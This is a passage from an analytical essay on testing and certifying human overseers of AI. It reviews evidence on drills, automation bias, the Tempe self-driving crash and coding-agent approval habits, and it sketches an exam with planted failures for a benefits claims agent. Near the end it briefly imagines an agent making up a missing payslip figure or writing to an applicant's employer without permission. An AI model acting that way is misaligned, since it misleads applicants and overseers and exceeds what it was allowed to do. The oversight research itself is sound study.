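Dawkins and Haney (2026) note in *Beyond the Click* that experts still disagree about whether phishing tests are worthwhile. Evidence from randomised trials suggests that the tests bring employers a small benefit at best, and it doesn't rule out harm.

### Learning the test

People can also get better at a test without getting better at the job. Suppose that a share *q* of the faults in an exam for overseers also appeared in the training course. A candidate who recognises all of those, and catches new faults at a rate *h*, will have an expected score of

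q + (1 − q)h.

If Boris catches every fault he saw in the course and 60% of new ones, he will score 80% on an exam split evenly between the two. An employer who took that score as his hit rate on new faults would expect him to miss one in five, but he would miss two in five.

Screeners' hit rate rose at the airport where Buser and colleagues studied fictional threats, but the rise could reflect familiarity with the stored images as well as skill. Showing screeners entirely new images alongside the old ones would have helped separate the two.

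Phishing tests don't seem to have this problem, at least at the university. Hydari and colleagues recorded whether each email relied on authority, urgency, money, curiosity or an apparent connection with the university. They then measured the similarity of successive emails by dividing the number of features they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, an email using urgency and authority and another using urgency and money share one of three features, so their similarity is one third.

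By the researchers' higher estimate, clicking on one test email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two had no features in common, and by 11.1 points when they had the same ones. Part of this increase may reflect a lasting weakness in some people for urgent messages, for instance, which the adjustment would not fully remove. Either way, the figures give no sign that staff had learned to recognise the test emails. If they had, a click should have made them less likely to click when a similar email followed.

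An employer can also improve the score without anyone learning anything. At the hospital, 31% of recipients clicked on the email about vacation policy but only 2% on one about an Outlook password. A security manager under pressure to show progress could send the vacation email in January and the password email in June. The drop from 31% to 2% would look like a large improvement, although training had lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 points. This could also happen unintentionally, because a manager may run out of good ideas for fake emails.

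People can also score well by not reading their email. When the university's system tracked whether people opened the fake emails, it recorded only 35% as opened. Most of those who "passed" may therefore never have looked at the message.

Trainers who know the scoring sheet may concentrate on whatever earns points. None of the phishing studies measured this, but examiners can check for it by including faults that no course has used and comparing how often candidates catch new and familiar faults. If the two kinds are equally hard, the difference between the rates shows how much candidates have learned about the exam itself. The US nuclear regulator's requirement for new events in every scenario serves the same purpose.

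### Distrust and tired responses

Frequent drills may teach people to assume the next alarm is also a drill. If the heating-aid office stages one failure a month and has one real failure a year, only one failure in 13 is real. If it instead stages failures in three of every 100 decisions, the rate airports use for bags, and one decision in 10,000 is really wrong, staged failures outnumber real ones by 300 to 1, and an overseer who assumed every suspicious file was a drill would almost always be right.

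There is reason to worry that drills can make people worse, but few studies have measured this directly. In the 15-month phishing trial, some employees saw a warning at the top of each fake email. The company did not add these warnings to other suspicious messages, and Lain and colleagues point out that employees may have learned to associate them with exercises. If so, employees might take a warning on a real attack less seriously, though the trial did not test this.

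The evidence on fatigue is more encouraging. Employees in the same trial kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate for 15 months, and those who received thanks or confirmation for a correct report went on to report more. At the hospital, employees completed 23% of first training sessions and 24% of repeat sessions, so repetition did not cause the low interest. But pressing a "report" button takes a second, and someone who remains willing to do that may still be unwilling to spend an hour on an alarm that is probably fake.

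Distrust is harder to measure. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, guidance from a British centre for security research, advises employers not to test staff in secret or punish those who fail, because staff may feel watched and come to see the security team as an enemy. This advice is sensible but conflicts with the need for surprise. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tests take place but not when, as the companies in the phishing trials generally did. Even then, a test can cause too much confusion, which is why the company in the 15-month trial cancelled a fake message that imitated a fraud in the chief executive's name.

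Most of the 25 employees interviewed after the six-week trial thought well of the tests. But they had volunteered for the interviews, and their company had run such tests for years, so employees who resented the tests may not have volunteered, or may have got used to them.

The airport system avoids much of this problem by revealing a fictional threat as soon as the screener reports it. The screener has to respond before learning whether the threat is real, and guessing that it's fictional saves little effort. An office could do the same by telling overseers that a failure was staged as soon as they flagged it. The test would then measure whether overseers notice failures, but not how well they carry out the later steps of oversight. To test those steps, the office would have to let some exercises continue, and overseers would sometimes spend an hour tracing a fault that didn't exist.

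### Employers who rely on the certificate

A certificate can do harm even if everyone who holds it has become better at the job, because an employer may decide that certified overseers make other safeguards unnecessary. The case for this danger rests on argument rather than measurement, but the arithmetic shows how large the harm could be.

Suppose that an automatic check catches 80% of the heating-aid system's wrong decisions and Anna catches 60% of the rest. Together they miss 20% × 40% = 8%. If training for a certificate raises her hit rate to 80%, they will miss only 4%. But if the office manager then switches off the automatic check to save money, Anna will miss 20% on her own, two and a half times as many as the two missed together before she was certified. She would have to catch 92% to make up for the missing check. This assumes that she is equally good at catching every kind of wrong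 decision. If the check mostly catches the ones she finds hardest, even more will get through without it.

The phishing trials suggest that a company that removed its email warnings because its staff were trained would probably end up with more clicks. In the 15-month trial, employees clicked on about 10% of the fake emails without a warning and under 4% of those with a short one. The warning prevented more than six clicks per 100 emails, while training at the hospital prevented fewer than two. The comparison is rough because the employers and emails were different, and some staff may have learned that a warning meant an exercise.

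Governments can also reduce training and rely more on a test. Finland changed its driving licence in July 2018, partly to make it cheaper, as Rajamäki (2022) explains in *Car driving licenses for 17-year-olds*. It reduced compulsory teaching, replaced a three-phase course with a single phase, and lengthened the driving test from 45 to 60 minutes. This may be reasonable if the test is good and the old lessons did little, and the evidence on skid courses suggests that some of them did little. The same law made it easier for 17-year-olds to get a licence, so comparing accident figures from before and after the change would not isolate the effect of relying more on the test.

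Researchers could measure how much employers rely on certification by recording which checks each office uses before its overseers are certified and again a year later, then comparing the changes with those at offices still waiting for certification. Testing the overseers could not reveal this reliance, because their scores would stay the same if a manager switched off an automatic check.

### How often drills backfire

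Five randomised trials, including the doll trial, compared people's later behaviour with that of a group that had not had the training. Results from the doll trial and the 15-month phishing trial suggested harm, while the hospital trial and the six-week phishing trial found benefits. The fifth, an earlier phishing trial by Caputo and colleagues that Ho and colleagues describe, found no significant difference. Non-randomised studies of drivers also had mixed results, with signs of harm from two Norwegian courses and no effect in Finland.

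Five trials, two of which backfired, are too few to estimate how often drills do harm. The share among all drills is probably lower than two in five, because surprising harm attracts attention. Pooled results from medical training also show large average benefits for practised procedures. But drills have backfired often enough that good intentions and enthusiastic participants are not sufficient evidence that a drill is safe.

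In the cases that seem to have gone wrong, people made mistakes that could do no harm. Drivers skidded on an empty track, people who clicked on the fake email saw a friendly web page, and students returned the doll to school on Monday. Hydari and colleagues think such harmless endings can embolden people. This fits these cases, but a harmless ending can't be enough to make people do worse, because the hospital's fake emails were harmless too and its employees did slightly better.

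These programmes also gave people only brief practice in the skill they would need. A few hours on a track or seconds on a web page can make people more confident about handling a danger without making them much better at it. Longer practice with feedback might prevent this, but none of the trials compared short and long versions of the same drill.

### Early signs of a backfire

Questionnaires are a poor way to detect training that makes people worse. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a pooled analysis of 69 studies of security training. Forty-eight measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, sometimes through self-reports. Training improved results overall, but the researchers found only minimal changes in behaviour, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An employer who asked only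 whether overseers had learned something would nearly always get a positive result.

Asking overseers how confident they are is more useful if the employer can compare their answers with their performance. Overseers could estimate, before and after a drill, what share of seeded failures they would catch. If an overseer's estimate rose from 80% to 95% while he continued to catch 80%, he would have become more confident but no better at catching failures.

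Employers can also watch how overseers work, preferably after randomly choosing who takes the drill first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

observations. If a drill lowered the hit rate from 80% to 70%, each group would have to face about 290 failures. With one real failure in 10,000 decisions, that would take 2.9 million decisions per group. Seeded failures would provide the same number far sooner.

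The share of files that overseers open may give an even earlier signal, because every decision counts as an observation. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 decisions per group, or roughly four months' work in an office that handles 10,000 applications a year. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more decisions, spread across many overseers.

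Skilled overseers may open fewer files because they know which ones to skip, but the drop becomes worrying if their hit rate on seeded failures also falls. If overseers instead open more files and raise more false alarms without catching more failures, the drill has made them nervous, and the office is doing extra checks that protect nobody.

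## How well people supervise AI, and whether training helps

The drills that seem to have backfired were for drivers, office workers and schoolgirls. Researchers have also measured how well people supervise AI, usually by giving them wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they accept it. Professionals often do, and there is little evidence that training helps.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

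In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ordinary reference works and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

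Three other doctors, who did not know which group anyone was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Advice without added errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

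These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound AI advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, for whom one group received wrong advice. Only about 62% of that group's first-choice diagnoses for those three would have been right, even though the doctors had just taken a course on judging AI critically.

Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice, which the comparison group had, rather than from automation bias. A doctor who ignored the bad recommendation but could not diagnose the illness alone would also have been wrong. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. The same is true of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which reports a trial with 60 doctors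 who had all had AI training.

A breast screening study more usefully compared wrong advice with no advice. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how Taib and colleagues had radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases. Radiologists found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also searched these images a little less actively when using the AI.

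In another 14 cases the AI had flagged something harmless. Radiologists who used it correctly cleared 39% of these women, compared with 21% for those without it. They resisted false alarms but trusted the AI when it flagged nothing. That should worry the heating-aid office if its system marks doubtful applications for review, because the overseer may barely look at the unmarked ones. The radiologists had little experience with such tools, though, and may learn to allow for this tendency.

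Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that found no bias all used experts doing something close to their own job. This criticism is fair for much of the research, but the radiologists were experts reading mammograms. Experiments may also overstate how well people catch failures, because failures are rarer at work and people are more likely to miss rare ones (the prevalence effect).

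### Warnings, lessons and the effort of correcting

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells. On those ten, students made errors 13% of the time if they had been told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 20% if told that 80% were correct, and 29% if told nothing about accuracy.

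The warned students did about as well as the others when the AI was right. In the terms used for Anna and Boris, their hit rate rose from 71% to 87% with hardly any more false alarms, which a change of threshold alone would not do. Presumably the warning made them look at the cells rather than the label. But in this task anyone who looked could see the answer, and a warning can't help an overseer who opens the file and doesn't know what a normal pension is.

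In the next experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make mistakes reduced errors on the wrongly labelled samples from about 30% to 17%. In a third experiment, people who worked without the AI made fewer errors than those who had both the AI and the warning.

Results are less encouraging for harder tasks. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online workers answered a logic question or made an estimate, saw a language model's advice and could change their answer. Half of the advice was bad. The researchers calculated two rates:

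share of good advice accepted = accepted good advice / all good advice,

share of bad advice rejected = rejected bad advice / all bad advice.

The researchers counted only cases in which the AI's advice differed from the person's own answer. On the logic questions, a one-line reminder to verify the advice improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Highlighting words the model was unsure of, or leaving out its final answer, made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. On the estimates, none of these changes improved the balance. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

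Training in using AI may even leave people worse off. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published in 2023 by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. One task was designed so that the language model GPT-4 would tend to mislead. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts. With around 125 people in each group, the gap between the last two could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that teaching people to get more out of the model also helped them catch its mistakes.

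A course could instead teach the particular ways in which a system fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define when a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors,

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct outputs that fit it.

Suppose the heating-aid system makes 20 errors in 200 decisions. Eight of them involve a pension entered as a yearly sum, and the system handles four other such pensions correctly. The coverage is 8/20, or 40%, and the error ratio is 8/4, or 2. An overseer who learned to open every file with a yearly pension would catch eight errors and raise four false alarms. A broader pattern, such as "complicated applications", might cover more errors, but it would include too many correct decisions to be a useful lesson.

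Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people such patterns for an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and 18 of them got better at predicting which questions it would get wrong. The study had no untaught group, and people saw the same questions before and after the teaching. People also applied some lessons to questions the lessons did not fit. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy in predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%.

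In an earlier trial with the same patterns, Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching did not improve people's final answers. The two results are compatible because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. An overseer in that position needs a colleague to pass the case to, and it would be wrong to score them as having failed.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns worth teaching. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 38% of its errors, and only one for the stronger GPT-4o, which covered 11%. Two models, both now outdated, are too few to establish a trend. But if the remaining errors of a good system follow no simple pattern, an exam on known patterns will be a poor test of how an overseer would handle the failures they will meet.

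In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to flag wrong figures and supply the right ones let more errors stand than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three of the ten figures were all right or all wrong, though their main findings are about other things. In other studies that Vicente and Matute cite, people who saw a system fail early followed it less. They may then also avoid a system that is usually better than they are, which is the same risk as with Anna's day of constant failures.

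Showing people an AI's reasons has had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which heat maps showed radiologists which parts of an image the AI had relied on. Among the least experienced, automation bias on manipulated cases fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the other cases, radiologists with AI and heat maps were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the improvement did not come from rejecting all of the AI's advice. However, a pooled analysis that Vicente and Matute cite found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together.

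*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop for middle-school pupils. Pupils who had attended accepted fewer vague prompts for a chatbot, but overall they were not clearly better at telling vague prompts from precise ones, so greater caution can easily be mistaken for skill. They did become more discerning about the chatbot's answers.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

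Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer avoid her. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes and was watching a video on her phone, which she had put at the centre console. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards it.

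An attentive driver would probably have had enough time. At 40 miles per hour, roughly the car's speed, it would have covered about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs

17.9 × 1.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 50 metres

to stop. That would have left nearly three seconds in which to notice her. A person could not have seen her in the dark as early as the car's sensors did, but even late braking would have made the impact less severe. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or lessened it, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

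It also blamed the company. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise kept two, Fortune (2019) reports. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars to see whether operators were watching the road.

An exam would probably not have prevented this. Nothing suggests that the operator couldn't see a pedestrian or press a brake, and she would surely have left the phone alone with an examiner beside her. She may have had the kind of competence that Rethans and colleagues measured in Dutch doctors' exams, but not performed as well at work. A second person in the car, or a manager who watched the recordings, would have been a better safeguard.

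Better software would also have helped. Uber told investigators that its revised system would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### What the rules ask of vehicle supervisors

California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Under the text published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company with a permit for "drivered" testing must have a test driver present on public roads. The new rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,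 Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A remote driver controls a vehicle from elsewhere, while a remote assistant helps a vehicle that is still driving itself.

California has long required companies to train their test drivers, including practice behind the wheel, but it seems to let the companies largely decide who has learned enough. Under a 2022 ordinance, Germany requires the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle to have an engineering or similar technical qualification. This shows that a supervisor can understand the vehicle, but it is little evidence of whether they will notice a fault at the end of a shift.

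Nobody seems to have published a comparison of test drivers' or remote supervisors' exam scores with their later performance on the road. Companies may well have the data to make one, since their vehicles record so much.

Any such exam would have to match the job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from *error detection*, in which the person has to find the mistake. A remote assistant who responds to a vehicle's request for help is doing handover. The operator in Tempe had the harder task of error detection, because the car did not detect its own error.

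### Approving what software agents do

An AI agent acts on its own over many steps. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Many of these tools ask for permission before risky steps but let users turn these requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users set the agent to approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they stop checking every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong. A later Anthropic engineering post reports that users approve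 93% of permission requests.

Outside researchers have found signs of both trust and control. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) found that users of the coding tool Cursor accepted the agent's code more often if they had more work experience. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers said they planned the work themselves and checked the results closely, though people may check more closely when a researcher is watching.

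These figures measure habits rather than skill. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and two of the actions would do harm. A user who approves 93% of the requests refuses 70, which may include both harmful actions, one or neither, so the approval rate doesn't show how many the user caught. To calculate a hit rate, someone has to know which actions were harmful, either by reviewing them afterwards or by planting some.

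Interruptions are just as ambiguous. A programmer may stop the agent because it is about to delete a database or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Experienced users probably also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to step in. The people who reach hundreds of sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with favourable attitudes towards AI caught fewer of its errors, so the users who stay may not be the best overseers.

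Logs can reveal some failures of supervision. If a user approves a 400-line change two seconds after it appears, we can be confident that they haven't read it. If they approve it after ten minutes, we can't tell whether they spent that time reading it or doing something else.

### Failures that a better overseer would have avoided

Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. A more capable overseer helps only with the second of these, so an employer who blames the overseer for every failure will learn little about overseers.

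Some experiments make it possible to roughly separate the errors people could have avoided from those they would have made anyway. Radiologists using AI missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed. Radiologists without AI missed 29% of the same cancers, so nearly half of the misses would probably have happened anyway. The radiologists had the ability to avoid the other 32 percentage points.

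The logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* allow a similar calculation. After seeing the advice, people got 46% right. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the machine's, they would have got 62% right. Better judgement about when to trust the machine could therefore have raised their score by up to 16 percentage points. In the remaining 38% of cases, both the person and the machine were wrong, so better judgement about which to trust would not have helped.

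Too little time can also make good supervision impossible. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each takes a minute to check, an hour of its work needs more than three hours of checking. The overseer has to skip some actions, and some failures will be among them however well the overseer chooses. A lack of authority has the same effect, for example when an overseer needs a manager's signature to hold back letters.

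In Tempe the danger was visible, there was probably time to react, and the operator could brake without asking anyone. The operator could have prevented the failure, but the employer could have prevented it at least as easily.

### Does oversight wear away expertise?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a person left to take over when an automated system fails gets little practice at the task, yet has to do it when it is unusually difficult. The best overseers are those who learned the job before it was automated, and they eventually retire. In the heating-aid office, staff who once worked out pensions by hand would recognise a monthly pension of 14,000 euros as absurd, but someone hired later to watch the system might not.

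The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less watchful.

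AI can also make it harder for people to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some of 52 mostly junior programmers an AI assistant while they learned a new software library. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. These programmers were learning rather than overseeing, but future overseers will have learned their trade with AI assistance.

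People can also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. After the assisted part of their experiments, Vicente and Matute had people classify more samples without the AI. In the second experiment, people who had not been warned still misclassified 28% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, twice the rate in the warned group. In the first experiment, the unwarned group's error rate fell from 29% to 19% once the AI was off, so removing the AI undid some of the harm.

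The main evidence on the other side comes from pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. In a study of manual flying skills, Casner, Geven and Recker found that airline pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft reasonably well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the automatic displays. Pilots who followed the flight more actively while the automation was on seemed to have retained these mental skills better.

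That suggests people lose expertise mainly when they stop thinking through the cases, which can happen while they are formally overseeing them. Overseers get regular practice at the judgement the job needs if they decide a sample of applications before seeing the system's answer. If they only click "approve", they get no such practice, and a certificate from three years ago would be poor evidence of what they can still do.

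### Differences between people and between workplaces

A personal certificate is useful only if people differ enough in the share of failures they catch. If everyone in an office catches about the same share, it hardly matters whom the office appoints. The studies described here and one of tutors allow a rough comparison.

| What differed | People's results when the AI was wrong | Gap in points |
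|---|---|---|
| *Person:* very experienced or inexperienced radiologists | 45.5% or 19.8% correct | 26 |
| *Person:* most or least experienced radiologists, in another study | 30.0% or 41.7% showed automation bias | 12 |
| *Person:* tutors or online workers | 66% or 75.5% wrong | 10 |
| *Conditions:* no AI or an AI that missed the cancer | 71% or 39% of cancers found | 32 |
| *Conditions:* heat maps or none, least experienced radiologists | 20.0% or 41.7% showed automation bias | 22 |
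| *Conditions:* warned of errors or told nothing | 13% or 29% wrong | 16 |

The top row comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, to build up trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were right, all the experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half correctly.

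In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made decisions about tutoring and sometimes saw wrong AI labels. Their individual error rates had a standard deviation of 21 points, but some or all of that spread could be due to chance, depending on how many wrong labels each tutor judged. If each judged only five, chance alone would produce a spread that wide. If each judged 20, chance would produce about 11 points, and most of the spread would reflect real differences between tutors.

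We can express the real differences as a share of all the variation in single decisions. If overseers' true hit rates average *p* and have a standard deviation of *s*, that share is

s² / (p(1 − p)).

In the airport data on fictional threats, differences between screeners accounted for about 2% of the variation in detection. With an average hit rate of 85%, this means a standard deviation of about 5 points between screeners. In Dratsch's experiment, the gaps between experience groups correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 points, or 6% of the variation, if we assume groups of equal size. This underestimates the total differences between radiologists, because people with the same experience also differ. None of these studies followed the same overseers through different workplaces, which would be necessary to properly separate the effect of the person from that of the conditions.

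Even 2% to 6% can matter, because an overseer makes thousands of decisions. Choosing the better half of candidates raises the average hit rate by about 0.8 × r × s, where r is the correlation between the test and performance at work, and s is the standard deviation of candidates' hit rates in percentage points. At r = 0.5, the gain is 2 points if s is 5, and a little over 4 points if s is 11. The one-sentence warning in Vicente and Matute's first experiment produced a gain of 16 points, although the participants were students doing an easy task.

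A certificate looks more useful as a way to exclude the weakest candidates. Suppose an office requires a hit rate of at least 75% and candidates average 85%. If the standard deviation of their hit rates, s, is 5 percentage points, only about one candidate in 40 falls short, and a test would mostly inconvenience capable people. If s is 11, nearly one in five falls short, and a test to find them would be worth some effort.

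The test would still have to give employers new information. The clearest differences between people in these studies are associated with experience, which employers can already see on a CV. Among the traits that Beck and colleagues measured, attitudes towards AI, which they measured with a six-item questionnaire, best predicted who caught errors. The questionnaire worked because participants had no reason to lie, but candidates for a certificate would soon learn to sound sceptical.

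## How a certificate for AI overseers could be built and checked

An office could use a checklist or an experiment to show that its overseers meet the EU's rules. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two methods in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into statements that an auditor can tick. For example, it might state that the system has a stop button, or that someone has told the overseers that they tend to trust its output too much. Auditors already work this way in other fields, and even a small company can afford it. But an office could meet every item on the list and still have overseers who catch no errors. The list could also grow without end, because an auditor who asks about training could also ask about its length, its content and the trainer.

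In an experiment, overseers watch an AI system for a set time while researchers record whether they spot bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. It also costs far more and needs people who know how to run such studies, and results from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office. Some failures have no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

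Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This seems the wrong rule, since an office with a stop button but poor overseers would get a clear result and skip the experiment. It would be better to decide by possible harm, and require an experiment wherever a missed failure could lead to someone losing their income. Langer and colleagues accept that stricter rules may suit riskier uses. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always defend its choices afterwards. An exam with a published pass mark would be one such standard.

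### An exam for someone who supervises a claims agent

Suppose the town office replaces its heating-aid system with an AI agent that reads applicants' documents, writes to them for missing papers, decides each claim and orders the payment. Anna supervises the agent and can correct its decisions, hold back its letters, limit what it may do or stop it. Real agencies are moving in this direction. Maryland, for example, has hired Anthropic to provide an assistant that will help caseworkers verify documents and check eligibility, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). The numbers in the example below are invented.

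The examiners first list the failures Anna has to catch. SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, has good records of errors because state auditors re-check random samples of cases and note where and how each error occurred. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives examples such as wages entered wrongly and housing costs that a household reported but the agency ignored. An agent reading the same paperwork could make the same mistakes.

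Other scenarios can come from the news. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that thousands of pensioners and veterans in New Zealand missed a winter energy payment after a law change, because the payment was not on the list of those exempt from suspension. In the exam, the agent could apply a new rule exactly as written and stop payments that nobody meant to stop. This would be hard to notice because every decision would follow the rules. Staff can also point examiners to likely faults. In Hogan's *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (2026), employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

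Agents can also fail in ways that would not appear in records of clerks' work. An agent might make up the figure on a missing payslip instead of asking for it, or write to an applicant's employer without permission. Until offices have recorded enough of these incidents, examiners will have to imagine some of them.

The examiners settle on eight kinds of failure, write five examples of each, and mix them into three days of work.

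| Claims in the exam | Number | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 1,120 | Let them through |
| Odd-looking but correct | 40 | Let them through, perhaps after a look |
| Failures | 40 | Correct the decision, or limit or stop the agent |

The failures come at irregular times, and one whole morning has none, so candidates can't assume that something must be wrong by lunchtime.

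The odd-looking claims test whether candidates know when to leave the agent alone. In one, the household's income fell to zero because both parents lost their jobs in the same week. In another, refusals double because the town has lowered the income limit. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, and that their discretion can introduce new inconsistency and bias. An exam without such claims would reward the candidates most likely to override the agent when it is right.

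Examiners also have to make sure that candidates react to the fault and not to something else about the claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes tests of AI systems that review scientific papers, using one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors, graded as subtle, clear or blatant. Examiners could similarly give half the candidates a claim with the fault and the other half the same claim without it. If both halves flag the claim equally often, they aren't reacting to the fault. The researchers caution that their planted errors may not match the mix of errors in real papers, and staged failures may also differ from the mix of real ones.

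### Scoring the four steps

Anna's results on the four steps might look like this:

| Step | What counts as success | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She flags the claim | 32 of 40 |
| Diagnose | She finds the cause | 28 of 32 |
| Decide | She chooses a response that a panel of experts approved beforehand | 24 of 28 |
| Intervene | She carries it out fully and tells the right people | 22 of 24 |

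She handles 22 of the 40 failures well, or 55%, which is the product of her four success rates:

0.80 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.917 = 0.55.

The later rates probably overstate her ability, because she never had to diagnose the eight failures she missed, and those may well be the hardest. On the last afternoon, the examiners could show her each one and ask her to take over from there. They also shouldn't take marks off someone who holds back 300 letters before knowing what went wrong, because holding them back protects the applicants.

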